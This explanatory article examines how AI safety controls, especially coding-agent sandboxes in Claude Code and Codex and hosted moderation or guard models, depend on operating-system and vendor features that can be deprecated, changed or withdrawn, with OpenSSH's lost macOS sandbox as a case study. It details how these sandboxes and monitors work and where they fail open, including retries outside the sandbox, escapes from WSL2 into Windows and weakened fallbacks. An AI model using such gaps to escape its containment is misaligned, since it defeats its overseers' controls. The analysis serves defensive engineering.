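# AI safety controls that depend on features their owners can withdraw

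## What does it mean for a safety control to rest on someone else's feature?

An AI safety control is a technical means of limiting, filtering, monitoring or measuring what an AI system does. Many such controls work only as long as another company keeps some function available, such as a sandbox in an operating system, a filter in a cloud service, or a field in the interface through which software calls a model. That company owns the function and can change or remove it.

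A simple example is a coding agent, a language model that writes code and runs commands on someone's computer. Most users want it to leave everything outside their project alone. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a mode in which it may edit files inside the project folder but must ask before going further. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the operating system enforces this limit, using a built-in framework named Seatbelt on a Mac and a small tool named bubblewrap on Linux. An agent constantly starts other programs, such as the version-control tool git or a test runner, and those programs inherit the same limit. Codex could check its own edits, but it needs the operating system to restrict the programs it starts.

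### From policy to owner

OpenAI's policy is that the agent may write only inside the project folder. The control that enforces this policy is a sandbox, which limits the files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. The sandbox relies on a platform feature, meaning any function of an operating system, cloud service, chip or model interface on which someone builds a control. On a Mac, that feature is Seatbelt, and its owner, the company or project that can change or remove it, is Apple. OpenAI can change the policy or the control whenever it likes, but it can't stop Apple from removing Seatbelt from macOS.

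The US standards body NIST calls this kind of dependence *control inheritance*. The term covers any system that receives protection from controls, or portions of controls, that outside entities develop, assess and monitor. The coding agent inherits a portion of a control, because OpenAI decides which folders the agent can access and Apple supplies the mechanism that blocks the rest.

A control often depends on several features with different owners. On Linux, the sandboxing tool bubblewrap needs the kernel to let ordinary programs create "user namespaces", which are private views of the system. Anthropic warns users of its coding agent, Claude Code, that the default security policy on Ubuntu 24.04 and later stops bubblewrap from doing this until an administrator grants permission. The sandbox therefore depends on the bubblewrap project, the kernel developers and the Linux distribution. Two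 controls can also share a dependency. If an application uses one hosted filter to screen both its users' questions and its model's answers, shutting down the filter disables both controls. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several controls that were assumed to be independent.

When a safety control stops working, it fails open if the AI system carries on without it and fails closed if the system stops too. If the sandbox in Anthropic's Claude Code cannot start, Claude Code fails open by default and runs commands without a sandbox, but the `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it exit instead.

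Security engineers treat failing open as a design flaw. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, attributes it to wanting to keep a product running and support costs low, and warns that it gives administrators a false sense of security. Coding agents present the same temptation, because a developer will complain within minutes if an agent refuses to start but may never find out that it is running without a sandbox.

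Two related terms, "fail safe" and "fail secure", cause some confusion. NIST's *fail safe* describes a shutdown that prevents damage to specified resources, even though the failure might still compromise security. "Fail secure", in the NIST catalogue wording reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-7(18) Fail Secure*, means that the system must not enter an unsecure state if a boundary device fails. A door that unlocks in a power cut is fail safe for the people inside but not fail secure for the contents. "Fail closed" is nearer in meaning to "fail secure".

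### Three kinds of owner

Most agent sandboxes rely on features that operating system vendors own, and a single AI company may depend on several such features. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic's Claude Code uses Seatbelt or bubblewrap, while Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, runs in a virtual machine that relies on Apple's virtualisation framework on a Mac and Microsoft's equivalent on Windows.

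Cloud and chip vendors are the second kind. Suppose a company rents GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, through Microsoft's Azure cloud and uses it to check every answer a customer-service chatbot is about to give. GPT-4o is then a guard model, which classifies another model's inputs or outputs. Microsoft decides how long that deployment lasts. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, lists a Microsoft schedule under which standard GPT-4o deployments would retire on 31 March 2026, with automatic upgrades from 9 March. After an upgrade, the chatbot would be guarded by a different model from the one the company had tested. Chip makers own comparable features, such as a processor's signed record of the software it has loaded.

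Model providers, the third kind, own moderation endpoints, which are hosted services that score text or images for harmful content. OpenAI offers one for free. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, such as harassment or graphic violence, and the application's developer decides what to do at each score. Some developers reach it through another party's software, such as Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library, which includes a component called *OpenAI Moderation* that wraps OpenAI's classifier. An application that uses this component depends on both Mozilla.ai and OpenAI.

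### Five forms of withdrawal

Withdrawal is any act by the owner that stops a feature from doing what a control needs. The owner may remove the feature, or leave it in place but make it useless to the control.

Withdrawal of a feature is most orderly when its owner announces it in advance. On 28 April 2025 OpenAI notified developers that it would remove text-moderation, its older family of moderation models, and it shut them down on 27 October, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Developers had 182 days to prepare and a named replacement. Owners can also withdraw tools for measuring AI systems this way. In June 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would close its Evals platform, on which developers tested models, on 30 November.

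Deprecation is an owner's notice that people should no longer use a feature, though it may still work. The internet standard on the subject, *The Deprecation HTTP Response Header Field* (Dalal and Wilde, 2025), states that deprecation does not change how a resource behaves. A separate "sunset" date marks the end. OpenAI gives everything it deprecates a shutdown date, but Apple has left a long gap between deprecation and shutdown. jmmv.dev (2019), a programmer's blog, reported that Apple's command-line sandboxing tool was already listed as deprecated and still worked. A compiler message in *sandbox-darwin.c* (Janiyan, 2026), a post to a developers' mailing list, dates the deprecation of a related function to macOS 10.8, which came out in 2012. A deprecation notice is therefore a real warning, but it does not by itself establish whether or when the feature will stop working.

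A silent change is a change in a feature's behaviour that the owner doesn't tell users about. OpenAI warns in general terms that it plans to continuously upgrade the model behind its moderation endpoint, so policies that rely on the scores may need recalibration. If an application blocks posts that score 0.8 or more for violence, a post that it used to block could score 0.7 after an upgrade and go through, while every request still succeeds and the logs show no sign of a fault.

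The usual defence is version pinning, which means fixing the exact version of a model or feature that a control uses. OpenAI has published its moderation model under a dated name, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and under an alias that follows the latest version. Pinning to the dated name protects a control from silent changes but not from removal. When OpenAI closed text-moderation, it removed the numbered version 007 and the "latest" alias on the same day.

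Sometimes a control breaks because other software changes while the feature it depends on stays the same. In *Sandbox fails to initialize for zsh on macOS 26 Tahoe (darwin25)*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that every sandboxed command run through zsh, the Mac's default shell, failed without a message. The user concluded that Seatbelt, the macOS sandboxing feature, was working properly, but that zsh on that version of macOS read system values at startup that the sandbox's rules did not let it read. This is one person's bug report, though the mechanism is plausible.

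Under restricted access, a feature keeps working, but for fewer people. OpenAI officially applies this term to its fine-tuning service, which customers use to train a model further on their own examples, for instance to make a guard model. From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never used the service could not start. From 2 July, OpenAI also shut out those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 new training ends for everyone else. A team in this last group can keep using its existing guard until OpenAI retires the base model, but after 6 January it cannot retrain the guard to catch anything new.

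New prices or terms can have the same effect without any technical change. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it required 30 days' retention of customer data to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The purpose is reasonable, but a firm that may not leave its data with a supplier for a month still cannot use the model as a monitor. Price matters most for controls that make many calls. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reported that subscribers would have Fable 5 within their usual limits only until 7 July, and would then need usage credits. A monitor that reads every action of a busy agent could become too expensive, and its operator might start to check only a sample of the actions.

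The fifth form is removal ordered by a government, and Fable 5 is the clearest case. At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control directive to suspend access by any foreign national to Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and it got its first refusal at 9:59pm. 9to5Mac reported that people using Anthropic's apps could open new sessions on another model, while software that called Fable 5 directly received an error. Any monitor that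 used Fable 5 to review another system's work would have lost access to the model that evening.

A government can also cause a company to withdraw a feature without asking it to. When the UK demanded access to Apple users' encrypted data, Apple responded by withdrawing Advanced Data Protection, its strongest encryption option, from the UK market, according to the BBC's *UK backs down in Apple privacy row, US says*. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that Apple still could not offer it there in October 2025. Advanced Data Protection is not an AI control, but an AI control could depend on a similar feature.

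### Outages and attacks

A temporary outage looks identical to a withdrawal at first. OpenAI tells developers that a moderation step may fail and return an error instead of scores, and its sample code halts when that happens. If a developer instead treats missing scores as "not flagged", the control fails open in both an outage and a withdrawal. In an outage, the owner means to restore the feature, so it is sensible to wait, but a withdrawn feature may never return. On 12 June Anthropic could not tell its customers when Fable 5 would be back, so anyone depending on the model had to plan as if it were gone, although it did return on 1 July.

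An attacker who defeats a control finds a way past the feature but leaves it in place, as with "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Strengthening the control can fix that, whereas a withdrawal calls for a substitute. But an attack can also lead to a withdrawal. Anthropic understood the June directive, which ended with its customers losing the whole model, to rest on a report of a jailbreak.

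### Two measures of durability

A control's durability depends on two quantities. The first is the probability *p*(*t*) that the platform feature still serves the control after a time *t*. A feature can still exist without serving the control, as when a moderation endpoint's scores have drifted away from an application's thresholds. The second is the replacement time *r*, the time needed to notice a withdrawal and put a working substitute in place.

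Advance notice shortens the time a team goes without protection. If the owner gives notice *n* and the team immediately starts building a replacement that takes time *r*, the gap in protection is *r* − *n*, or zero if the notice is longer. A team that needs 30 days would have no gap with the 182 days that OpenAI allowed for text-moderation. It would have a 16-day gap with two weeks' notice, which OpenAI gives as an example for preview models. In the Fable 5 case, the team would still have been building its substitute when access returned.

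That arithmetic holds only if somebody reads the notice. Dalal and Wilde's standard would let software receive it automatically through a header, but API Evangelist's survey of 26,641 API providers found three that declare the header. The rest rely on emails, blog posts and changelogs. If the owner changes a feature without notice, most of the replacement time may pass before anyone knows that a replacement is needed.

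A feature that is more likely to be withdrawn can still leave a shorter expected gap in protection if it is quicker to replace. For example, if one feature has a 5% chance of withdrawal within a year and would take 300 days to replace, and another has a 50% chance and would take one day, the expected gap with no notice is 15 days for the first and half a day for the second (the numbers are only illustrative). During a gap, the AI system runs unprotected if the control fails open and does not run if it fails closed. Anyone writing a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, would need to know which applies.

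### Lock-in

Replacing a feature also tends to take longer as a developer builds more on it, a problem known as lock-in. On the first day, a developer can add or remove a free moderation endpoint such as OpenAI's by changing a few lines of code. A year later, the team has tuned a threshold for each category, sorted its human reviewers' queues by OpenAI's category names, and promised a regulator or a client a certain rate of missed content based on tests with that one model. The code is still easy to change, but the team has to redo the thresholds, queues and tests, because a score of 0.8 from one classifier does not mean the same as 0.8 from another. Publishers that built their comment moderation around Perspective API, Google's free service for scoring toxic comments, face this work as a result of its closure.

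Lock-in affects only *r*, not how likely the owner is to withdraw the feature. This effect is strongest where a feature has worked well for years, since a team then has little reason to limit what it builds on it.

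## How do coding agents' sandboxes depend on the operating system?

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the model decides to run the project's tests with `npm test`. The model usually runs in a data centre, so it sends the command as text to a program on the developer's machine. That program checks whether the command needs the developer's approval, then asks the operating system to start it with reduced permissions. When the tests try to open a file or a network connection, the kernel, the core of the operating system, allows or refuses it, with little involvement from the agent's own code.

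Checking a command's text can't protect as well as the operating system's limits do. `npm test` looks harmless, but it runs whatever script the project defines, and that script can start others. Anthropic explains that permission rules are applied before a command runs, while the operating system's limits hold even if the command does more than its name suggests. But the agent's maker has to build a different sandbox for each operating system, using the features available there.

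### The command on macOS

On a Mac, Codex runs commands through `sandbox-exec`, a small program that comes with macOS. According to its manual page, Apple's *SANDBOX-EXEC(1)* (2017), the program enters a sandbox defined by a set of rules, called a profile, and then runs the command inside it. Codex passes the profile as text on the command line (`-p`) and uses one that matches the mode the user has chosen, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

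Profiles have their own language, usually abbreviated to SBPL. kerrnel and rsesek, two engineers on the Chromium browser, described it in a 2020 design document as a subset of the programming language Scheme, and explained its basics themselves because Apple had published no documentation. A minimal profile for the test command could look like this:

```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow process-fork)
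(allow process-exec)
(allow file-read*)
(allow file-write* (subpath (param "PROJECT")))
```

| Line | Effect on `npm test` |
|---|---|
| `(version 1)` | Blocks nothing. It gives the version of the profile language. |
| `(deny default)` | Blocks everything that no other line allows, including all network connections. |
| `(allow process-fork)` and `(allow process-exec)` | Let the command start other programs. Without them, npm could not launch the test runner. |
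| `(allow file-read*)` | Lets the command read any file the user can read, including private keys. |
| `(allow file-write* …)` | Lets the command write inside the project folder. Writes anywhere else stay blocked. |

Seatbelt applies this profile to the command and everything it starts. According to Apple's *SANDBOX(7)* (2010), the system generally checks a restriction only when a process acquires a resource, so a process that already has a file open for writing can keep writing to it even if the profile forbids it. An agent therefore has to be careful about which open files it passes to a sandboxed command.

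Real profiles are much longer because ordinary programs need many small permissions that are easy to overlook. Claude Code's macOS profile takes up about 20 pages in the appendix of a white paper on coding agents by the security firm NCC Group.

### The same command on Linux

Linux has no single equivalent of Seatbelt, so agents combine several kernel features. The tool that does most of this work is bubblewrap, whose command is `bwrap`. It gives a program a private view of the machine. The following command sets roughly the same limits as the Mac profile:

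```
bwrap --ro-bind / / \
      --bind /home/ana/app /home/ana/app \
      --dev /dev --proc /proc \
      --unshare-pid --unshare-net \
      npm test
```

The first line makes the whole file system visible but read-only. The second makes the project folder writable again. The third supplies fresh copies of two system directories that most programs expect. The fourth hides the machine's other processes (`--unshare-pid`) and gives the command its own network with no outside connection (`--unshare-net`).

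Normally only an administrator may rearrange files and networks like this. Inside a user namespace, an ordinary user has an administrator's powers over a private view of the system, but gains no extra power outside it. Bubblewrap creates a user namespace and does the rest of its work there. OpenAI ships Codex with a helper program for machines where bubblewrap is missing, but it can't ship the kernel feature that lets ordinary users create namespaces, which it says the helper also needs.

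Seccomp is another kernel feature that filters system calls, which are the requests programs make to the kernel. It can refuse a whole type of request, such as opening a certain kind of connection, but it can't filter requests by file name. Codex uses seccomp by default. In Claude Code, it is optional and blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate.

The extra seccomp filter matters most on WSL2, the Linux environment that runs inside Windows. WSL2 starts Windows programs through a Unix socket, so Anthropic warns that only this filter can stop a sandboxed command from starting them. Without it, the command could open `cmd.exe` in Windows, where the Linux sandbox's limits do not apply.

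Landlock is a newer kernel feature that lets an ordinary program restrict its own access to files without a user namespace. Early versions of Codex relied on it, and its name is still an alias for the command that tests the Linux sandbox. In version 0.115, OpenAI moved the Linux sandbox to bubblewrap. Codex then stopped supporting WSL1, an older version of Microsoft's Linux environment that has no real Linux kernel, because WSL1 could not run the new sandbox. Support ended because OpenAI changed what Codex relied on, not because Microsoft withdrew a feature.

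The choice of feature also affects how the network limits behave. Claude Code sends a sandboxed command's traffic through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of allowed hosts. On Linux the command has no other network connection, and a tool named socat carries its traffic to the proxy. On a Mac the command shares the machine's network, and Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice describes two resulting differences. Git over SSH works in the Linux sandbox once the user allows the host, but it fails on a Mac. On a Mac, changing one setting lets commands reach servers running on the same computer, but that setting has no effect on Linux. A company that applies the same policy to developers on both systems will therefore get somewhat different sandboxes.

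### Why Windows is different

Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, but it still runs commands there. Anthropic advises users who want one to run Claude Code inside WSL2, where it uses the Linux sandbox.

In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes how OpenAI built its own sandbox for Windows. When Wiesen, an engineer, joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or give the agent full access. Windows had no ready-made counterpart to Seatbelt or bubblewrap, but the team considered three of its isolation features.

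AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox for apps, sets a real boundary, but it suits apps whose access needs are known exactly in advance. An agent runs shells, Git, Python, build tools and whatever else a task requires, so nobody can list beforehand everything it will need to access.

Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with its own clean desktop. Wiesen thought it offered stronger isolation and was far more compatible with arbitrary software. But Codex has to work with the developer's own files and tools, and moving these in and out of a separate machine would take extra setup. Home editions of Windows also don't include the feature.

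Mandatory Integrity Control gives processes and files a trust level and stops a process from writing to anything above its own level. OpenAI could have run Codex at a low trust level and relabelled the project folder to match, but then every other low-trust process on the computer could have written to the project.

The team's first prototype used older parts of Windows. Each file has a list of the identities that may change it, and Windows lets programs create identities that belong to no real person. Codex created one named `sandbox-write` and gave it permission to write in the project folder. It then ran commands with a "write-restricted token", which makes Windows check every write twice. The user must have permission, and so must at least one identity on a short list attached to the token, which includes `sandbox-write`. A command that tried to change the user's tax return would pass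 the first check and fail the second. The list also includes the built-in identity Everyone, so the agent can still write to any folder that both the user and Everyone may write to.

This prototype was designed to run without administrator rights, so it could not set firewall rules. To keep commands offline, it instead changed settings that many programs use, for example by pointing web traffic at a dead address. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" because a program can ignore the settings and open a connection directly.

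In the redesign, Codex asks for administrator rights once, during setup, and creates two Windows users. Commands that should stay offline run as one of them, `CodexSandboxOffline`, and a firewall rule blocks all of that user's outgoing traffic. This closed the gap but made the system more complicated. A new user can't read the developer's personal folders by default, so setup has to grant that access, and Codex needs a separate program to launch commands as another user.

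OpenAI's Windows sandbox depends on file permissions, restricted tokens, user accounts and the firewall. Microsoft is unlikely to remove any of these, since ordinary Windows security relies on them, but a change to any one of them could weaken the sandbox. For example, if a Windows update altered how the firewall matches users, commands could access the internet even while the limits on writing files still worked.

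### Claude Code and Codex compared

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* and OpenAI's documentation describe two products that use much the same kernel features on macOS and Linux but have different defaults.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt, through `sandbox-exec` |
| Linux and WSL2 | bubblewrap and socat, with seccomp optional | bubblewrap and seccomp |
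| Native Windows | No sandbox | OpenAI's own sandbox |
| Default writing | Working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | Workspace, including temporary folders |
| Default reading | Most of the machine, including credential files | Almost any file |
| Default network | Through the proxy, with an empty list of allowed hosts | Off |

Whether a sandbox is on by default determines who would be affected by a change in the operating system. If a macOS update broke Seatbelt profiles, it would affect nearly everyone who uses Codex on a Mac, but only those Claude Code users who had turned the sandbox on.

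The two sandboxes also cover different things. Claude Code's applies only to shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. If a developer blocks sandboxed commands from reading a folder of private keys, the agent's Read tool can still open it unless another rule forbids it. Helper programs that Claude Code starts, including hooks (scripts that run at set moments) and local MCP servers (which give the agent extra tools), run with the user's full access. For users who want a single boundary around everything, Anthropic suggests running the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine.

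Codex applies its limits to its own file edits as well as to commands. The network limit does not cover its web search, so the agent can search an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains even while commands have no network access. Calls to connected apps can also have effects other than running commands or changing files, and Codex relies on approvals for these.

Both companies protect the files that configure the agent, even inside the project folder. Codex keeps its `.codex` folder and Git's `.git` folder read-only. Claude Code blocks changes to its settings, Git hooks and shell startup scripts. Otherwise a sandboxed command could edit one of these files to loosen the restrictions the next time the agent ran.

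Claude Code and Codex can both run commands outside their sandboxes. When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a command, the model can try to run it again outside the sandbox. The developer decides whether to allow this in manual mode, and a separate classifier model decides in auto mode. In `bypassPermissions` mode, the retry normally runs without a prompt. Administrators can turn these retries off. Codex also prompts for approval before running a command outside its sandbox, and users can have a reviewer agent decide instead. If the review process breaks down, Codex does not run the action.

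### What Apple has deprecated and what it still uses

Apple has deprecated the `sandbox-exec` command and `sandbox_init`, the public function that a program can call to sandbox itself, but it still uses Seatbelt, the mechanism underneath them.

Apple's own app store depends on that mechanism. *State of the Sandbox* (Blochberger, Mueller and Federrath, 2019) reports that every app in the Mac App Store has had to run in a sandbox since 1 June 2012. An Apple support engineer has confirmed that this sandbox, called the App Sandbox, relies on the same underlying implementation as custom profiles. Apple is also still extending the sandbox system. In *Crossing the Golden Gate*, the security researcher Reguła (2026) found that macOS 27 protects the data folders of certain ordinary apps, such as Firefox, through rules inside `sandboxd`, a background program in the sandbox system.

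Accounts of when Apple deprecated the command vary. Simon Willison dates it to macOS Sierra (2016). According to a November 2019 post on jmmv.dev, the deprecation notice had been there for at least two major versions. The compiler message that Janiyan posted gives macOS 10.8, but for `sandbox_init` rather than the command.

Apple's manual pages clear up most of the confusion by showing that the function and the command were deprecated at different times. Apple's *osx man page for sandbox_init* (2011), dated 15 November 2011, already lists the function as deprecated. The command's manual page is marked "DEPRECATED" in a version dated 9 March 2017, but not in an older copy, Apple's *sandbox-exec(1)*. Apple's *sandbox_init(3) [mojave man page]* (2017) has the same March date and adds the label to each ready-made profile, so Apple probably revised the pages together. The best-supported dates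 are 2011 for the function and March 2017 for the command. Sierra was the current version of macOS in March 2017, so Willison had the right version, but his date was probably a few months too early.

The reason for the deprecation appeared in a 2025 thread on Apple's developer forum, *Crashing in sandbox-exec (FB16964888)*. Jade Lovelace of Lix, a project that makes software for building other software, had reported a bug with very long sandbox profiles. Lix sandboxes each build so that it can access only the files it should depend on, so the profile for a large build must list a huge number of paths. One attempt produced a pattern of length 66,460, above the maximum of 65,535, and others crashed `sandbox-exec`.

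Quinn, a support engineer at Apple, replied that Lix's approach was unsupported. Apple had never documented the profile language (SBPL) for outside developers and did not regard it as a public interface. Quinn said Apple had deprecated the functions for the same reason: "Without a supported SBPL, the API is effectively useless." Quinn still encouraged the developers to file a bug, since the sandbox team might change the implementation to help them.

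Apple has deprecated `sandbox-exec`, the tool Codex uses for its Mac sandbox. The sandbox also depends on a profile language that Apple never documented and made no promises to developers about. Apple could therefore change what a line in a profile means without breaking any commitment or having to correct any documentation.

Apple tells developers to use the App Sandbox instead. Developers set an app's "entitlements", which are permissions to reach particular resources, when they sign the app. Fixed permissions suit a photo editor better than an agent that works in different folders from day to day, and OpenAI rejected AppContainer on Windows for a similar reason. Quinn pointed out that code other than apps can use the App Sandbox, so it may be worth trying, but it isn't a direct substitute. Browser developers had the same problem years before coding agents existed. A comment in Chromium's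 source code (2016) notes that Apple deprecated the functions without providing a suitable replacement, and the code beneath it turns off the compiler's deprecation warning.

### Custom profiles on macOS 27

macOS 27 drops the ready-made named sandbox profiles for newly built software, but Codex doesn't need them because it writes its own. Apple set the release for 14 September 2026, according to 9to5Mac's *macOS 27 Golden Gate*. When Janiyan built the remote-login program OpenSSH on a beta in August, only the named profile was missing, and the build tools still found `sandbox_init`, the library function that applies a profile, and its header file.

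Evidence from after the release also suggests that macOS 27 did not break custom profiles. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026), published on 18 November, describes a macOS implementation alongside those for Linux and Windows. Anthropic's current documentation also lists macOS as a system that supports Claude Code's sandbox. If macOS 27 had broken custom profiles, Codex's default mode would have failed for every Mac user who upgraded, and OpenAI would be unlikely to have published that description two months after the release.

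Custom profiles therefore almost certainly still work in macOS 27, as does the `sandbox-exec` command that Codex passes them to. The evidence is indirect because none of these sources reports running `sandbox-exec` itself on the released system. Anyone with an upgraded Mac can check by running bash under the six-line profile above and trying to create one file inside the project folder and another outside it. Only the first should succeed. Anthropic recommends checking Claude Code in a similar way, by asking the agent to create a file named `sandbox-probe` in the home folder. For Codex, `codex sandbox macos` runs any command under the agent's limits, and an option logs what the sandbox blocked.

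### Breakage without removal

A sandbox can stop working even when the operating system still has every feature it uses. Ubuntu's policy for AppArmor, a Linux security system, stops bubblewrap from creating user namespaces, which disables it as a sandbox for agents. Ubuntu's makers had a good reason for the policy. User namespaces give ordinary programs access to parts of the kernel that normally only administrators can reach, and attackers have exploited bugs there, so restricting user namespaces makes the whole machine safer.

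Anthropic and OpenAI offer different remedies. Anthropic tells users to add an AppArmor rule that lets only bubblewrap create user namespaces, and the rule does not extend to commands inside the sandbox. OpenAI gives a one-line command that is easier to use but switches off the restriction for every program on the machine, so the user gives up a protection for the whole computer to sandbox the agent. The change lasts only until the next restart unless the user saves the setting, so the sandbox could stop working after a restart. Codex shows a warning at startup if its helper can't create a namespace.

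When OpenAI moved Codex from Landlock to bubblewrap, it made the sandbox depend on Ubuntu's decision about user namespaces. Landlock would have avoided this problem because it doesn't need a user namespace.

A container may also block the operations that bubblewrap needs, because it is itself a restricted environment. Claude Code has a weaker mode for this case, which Anthropic recommends only where the container already provides enough isolation. OpenAI advises configuring the container as the boundary and running Codex inside it with Codex's own sandbox turned off.

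The Cursor user whose zsh commands failed on macOS 26 traced the problem to four pieces of hardware information. The six-line profile above doesn't let zsh read them, so on macOS 26 bash runs under the profile but zsh exits without a message.

In later replies to *Sandbox fails to initialize for zsh on macOS 26 Tahoe (darwin25)*, Cursor's staff confirmed that zsh fails under a bare profile of this kind. However, they could not reproduce the failure in Cursor's actual sandbox, which allows more of these reads, and the user later wrote that the problem had gone away. Something else may have caused the failures in Cursor.

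Other programs have failed in similar ways. *Numpy segfaults when imported in an agent sandbox* reports that NumPy, a popular Python library for numerical work, crashed in Cursor's sandbox on macOS 26, apparently because it could not read the number of processor cores. *Mojo compiler crashes inside Codex sandbox on macOS* reports that the compiler for the Mojo programming language crashed in Codex when it could not read the size of the processor's memory caches. The sandbox maker can fix each case by allowing one more harmless read, but usually does so only after somebody's work has failed.

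All these macOS failures are safe at the kernel level, because the command does not run, but people may respond to them in unsafe ways. While Cursor's staff investigated the zsh report, they suggested that the user turn off the sandbox to get back to work. In Claude Code, the model can ask to rerun a single command outside the sandbox. A developer who has seen several harmless commands fail for no visible reason is likely to agree.

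## What happens to a control when the feature beneath it goes?

When a control loses the platform feature it relies on, the program that contains it may stop or carry on without the control. It may also keep reporting that the control works when it doesn't. If the feature disappears from the build tools, the program may not build at all.

| Outcome | What people see | Who finds out first |
|---|---|---|
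| The program stops | An error, or a program that exits | The user, at once |
| The program runs without the control | Normal operation, perhaps with a warning | Anyone who reads the logs or tests the control |
| The program reports a control that no longer works | Normal operation and a reassuring status | Possibly nobody, until something goes wrong |
| The program cannot be built | A compiler error | The developer, before users get the new version |

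Apple's changes in macOS 27 illustrate all four, and the remote-login program OpenSSH faced three of them over a single missing feature.

### OpenSSH loses its macOS sandbox

OpenSSH's server, sshd, has to process data from users before it knows who they are. It does this in a separate process with few privileges, and sandboxes that process where the operating system allows. OpenSSH's 2011 explanation, reproduced in DragonFly BSD's *History log of /dflybsd-src/crypto/openssh/sandbox-rlimit.c*, is that the sandbox should stop an attacker who takes over the process from using it to attack other computers or probe the kernel for weaknesses.

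On a Mac, OpenSSH used Seatbelt with a named profile, a set of rules that Apple writes and programs request by name. Miller (2011), in *sandbox for OS X*, chose `kSBXProfilePureComputation`, the strictest profile Apple offered. In tests, it stopped the process from starting other processes.

On 9 June 2026 Marius Schamschula told the OpenSSH mailing list that version 10.3 no longer built with the beta of Xcode 27, Apple's developer tools. On 14 August Janiyan tried to build version 10.5 and got the familiar warning that Apple had deprecated `sandbox_init`, and one error. The compiler did not recognise the profile's name because Apple had left it out of the macOS 27 SDK, the set of definitions developers use to build Mac software.

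Janiyan also found a warning in Apple's manual about programs built with the new SDK that still request named profiles: "Processes opting into them will be killed on attempt to do so." A developer who got past the compiler error by adding the missing definition would have produced a program that macOS kills. In sshd, that would probably have blocked every login. The build succeeded when Janiyan set it to leave out the sandbox.

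The next day Darren Tucker, an OpenSSH developer, answered Janiyan with a patch to `configure`, the script that checks a computer before a build and selects which features to include. The script had been choosing the macOS sandbox whenever it found `sandbox_init` and its header file. With the patch, it also checks that the SDK declares the profile. If the profile is missing, `configure` tries the next kind of sandbox on its list, or stops with an error if the person building OpenSSH specifically requested the macOS one. Tucker could test the patch only on an old Mac mini. He asked whether anyone, "especially Apple!", could help with a replacement for the sandbox.

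Janiyan applied the patch on a macOS 27 beta, and OpenSSH built without any special option. Only the named profile was missing, because Apple had removed its ready-made profiles but not Seatbelt itself.

Tucker's patch lets OpenSSH build where it previously failed, but the program then runs without its macOS sandbox. The only sign of this is a line of `configure` output ending in "no", which people who install a ready-made package never see. Someone who builds OpenSSH for others can avoid shipping it without the sandbox by requesting the macOS sandbox explicitly, so that the build fails if it is unavailable.

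### What protection remained

OpenSSH's last resort is a much weaker sandbox that works on many systems. The source file, *sandbox rlimit*, calls it minimal. It sets three limits to zero: how many files the process may open, how many processes it may start and how large a file it may write. This prevents new network connections, because the system counts each one as an open file, but it does not otherwise restrict what the process can ask the kernel to do.

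A macOS 27 build may not get even the minimal sandbox. Tucker (2012), in *CVS*, made `configure` disable it on systems where a function for waiting on network data fails when the limit on open files is zero. Janiyan's messages don't show whether macOS 27 has this problem. Either way, sshd still handles strangers' data in a separate process with few privileges.

OpenSSH (2026) published version 10.6 on 6 October, about three weeks after macOS 27 came out. According to the "Security" section of its release notes, sshd no longer supports sandboxing with the macOS 27 SDK or later because Apple removed the interface and left "no obvious alternative". A follow-up version came out on 5 November, 149 days after Schamschula's report, and OpenSSH's *Release Notes* list no replacement in it. Apple had deprecated the function more than a decade earlier, but long notice is of limited use without a supported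 alternative. OpenSSH could probably write a custom profile, as Codex does, but it would then depend on Apple's undocumented profile language.

Three months earlier, OpenSSH had made its Linux sandbox stricter. Before OpenSSH's *release 10.4* (2026), if sshd could not switch on seccomp, the Linux filter on requests to the kernel, it logged the error and carried on. It now exits, so people whose systems lack seccomp have to turn the sandbox off when they build the program. The two decisions can be reconciled because most Linux systems have seccomp, so a failure there suggests a problem with that machine. With the macOS 27 SDK, nobody can have the named profile, so a fatal error would shut out every Mac without making any of them safer.

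An earlier copy of the file that failed for Janiyan shows that the old macOS code also stopped if it could not apply its sandbox. In a similar failure in 2025, sshd could not set up its sandbox in the version of OpenSSH distributed by MacPorts, a collection of software for the Mac, so users' connections failed (neverpanic, 2025, in *openssh 10.0p2 fails to setup sandbox (and connections fail)*). neverpanic's comment concerns an extra sandbox patch, so the cause may have been MacPorts' own changes and not anything Apple did. On a Mac without a screen, a failure like this can lock out the administrator who needs to log in and fix it.

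### Why mandoc's maintainer deleted the code

The manual-page formatter mandoc also lost a named profile, one that blocks internet access and that it had used since July 2016. Mandoc's maintainer, Ingo Schwarze, explained in the discussion Janiyan had revived that the build script had always checked for that specific profile. Schwarze had not tested macOS 27 but expected mandoc to build there without a sandbox and without reporting a problem, much as OpenSSH does with Tucker's patch.

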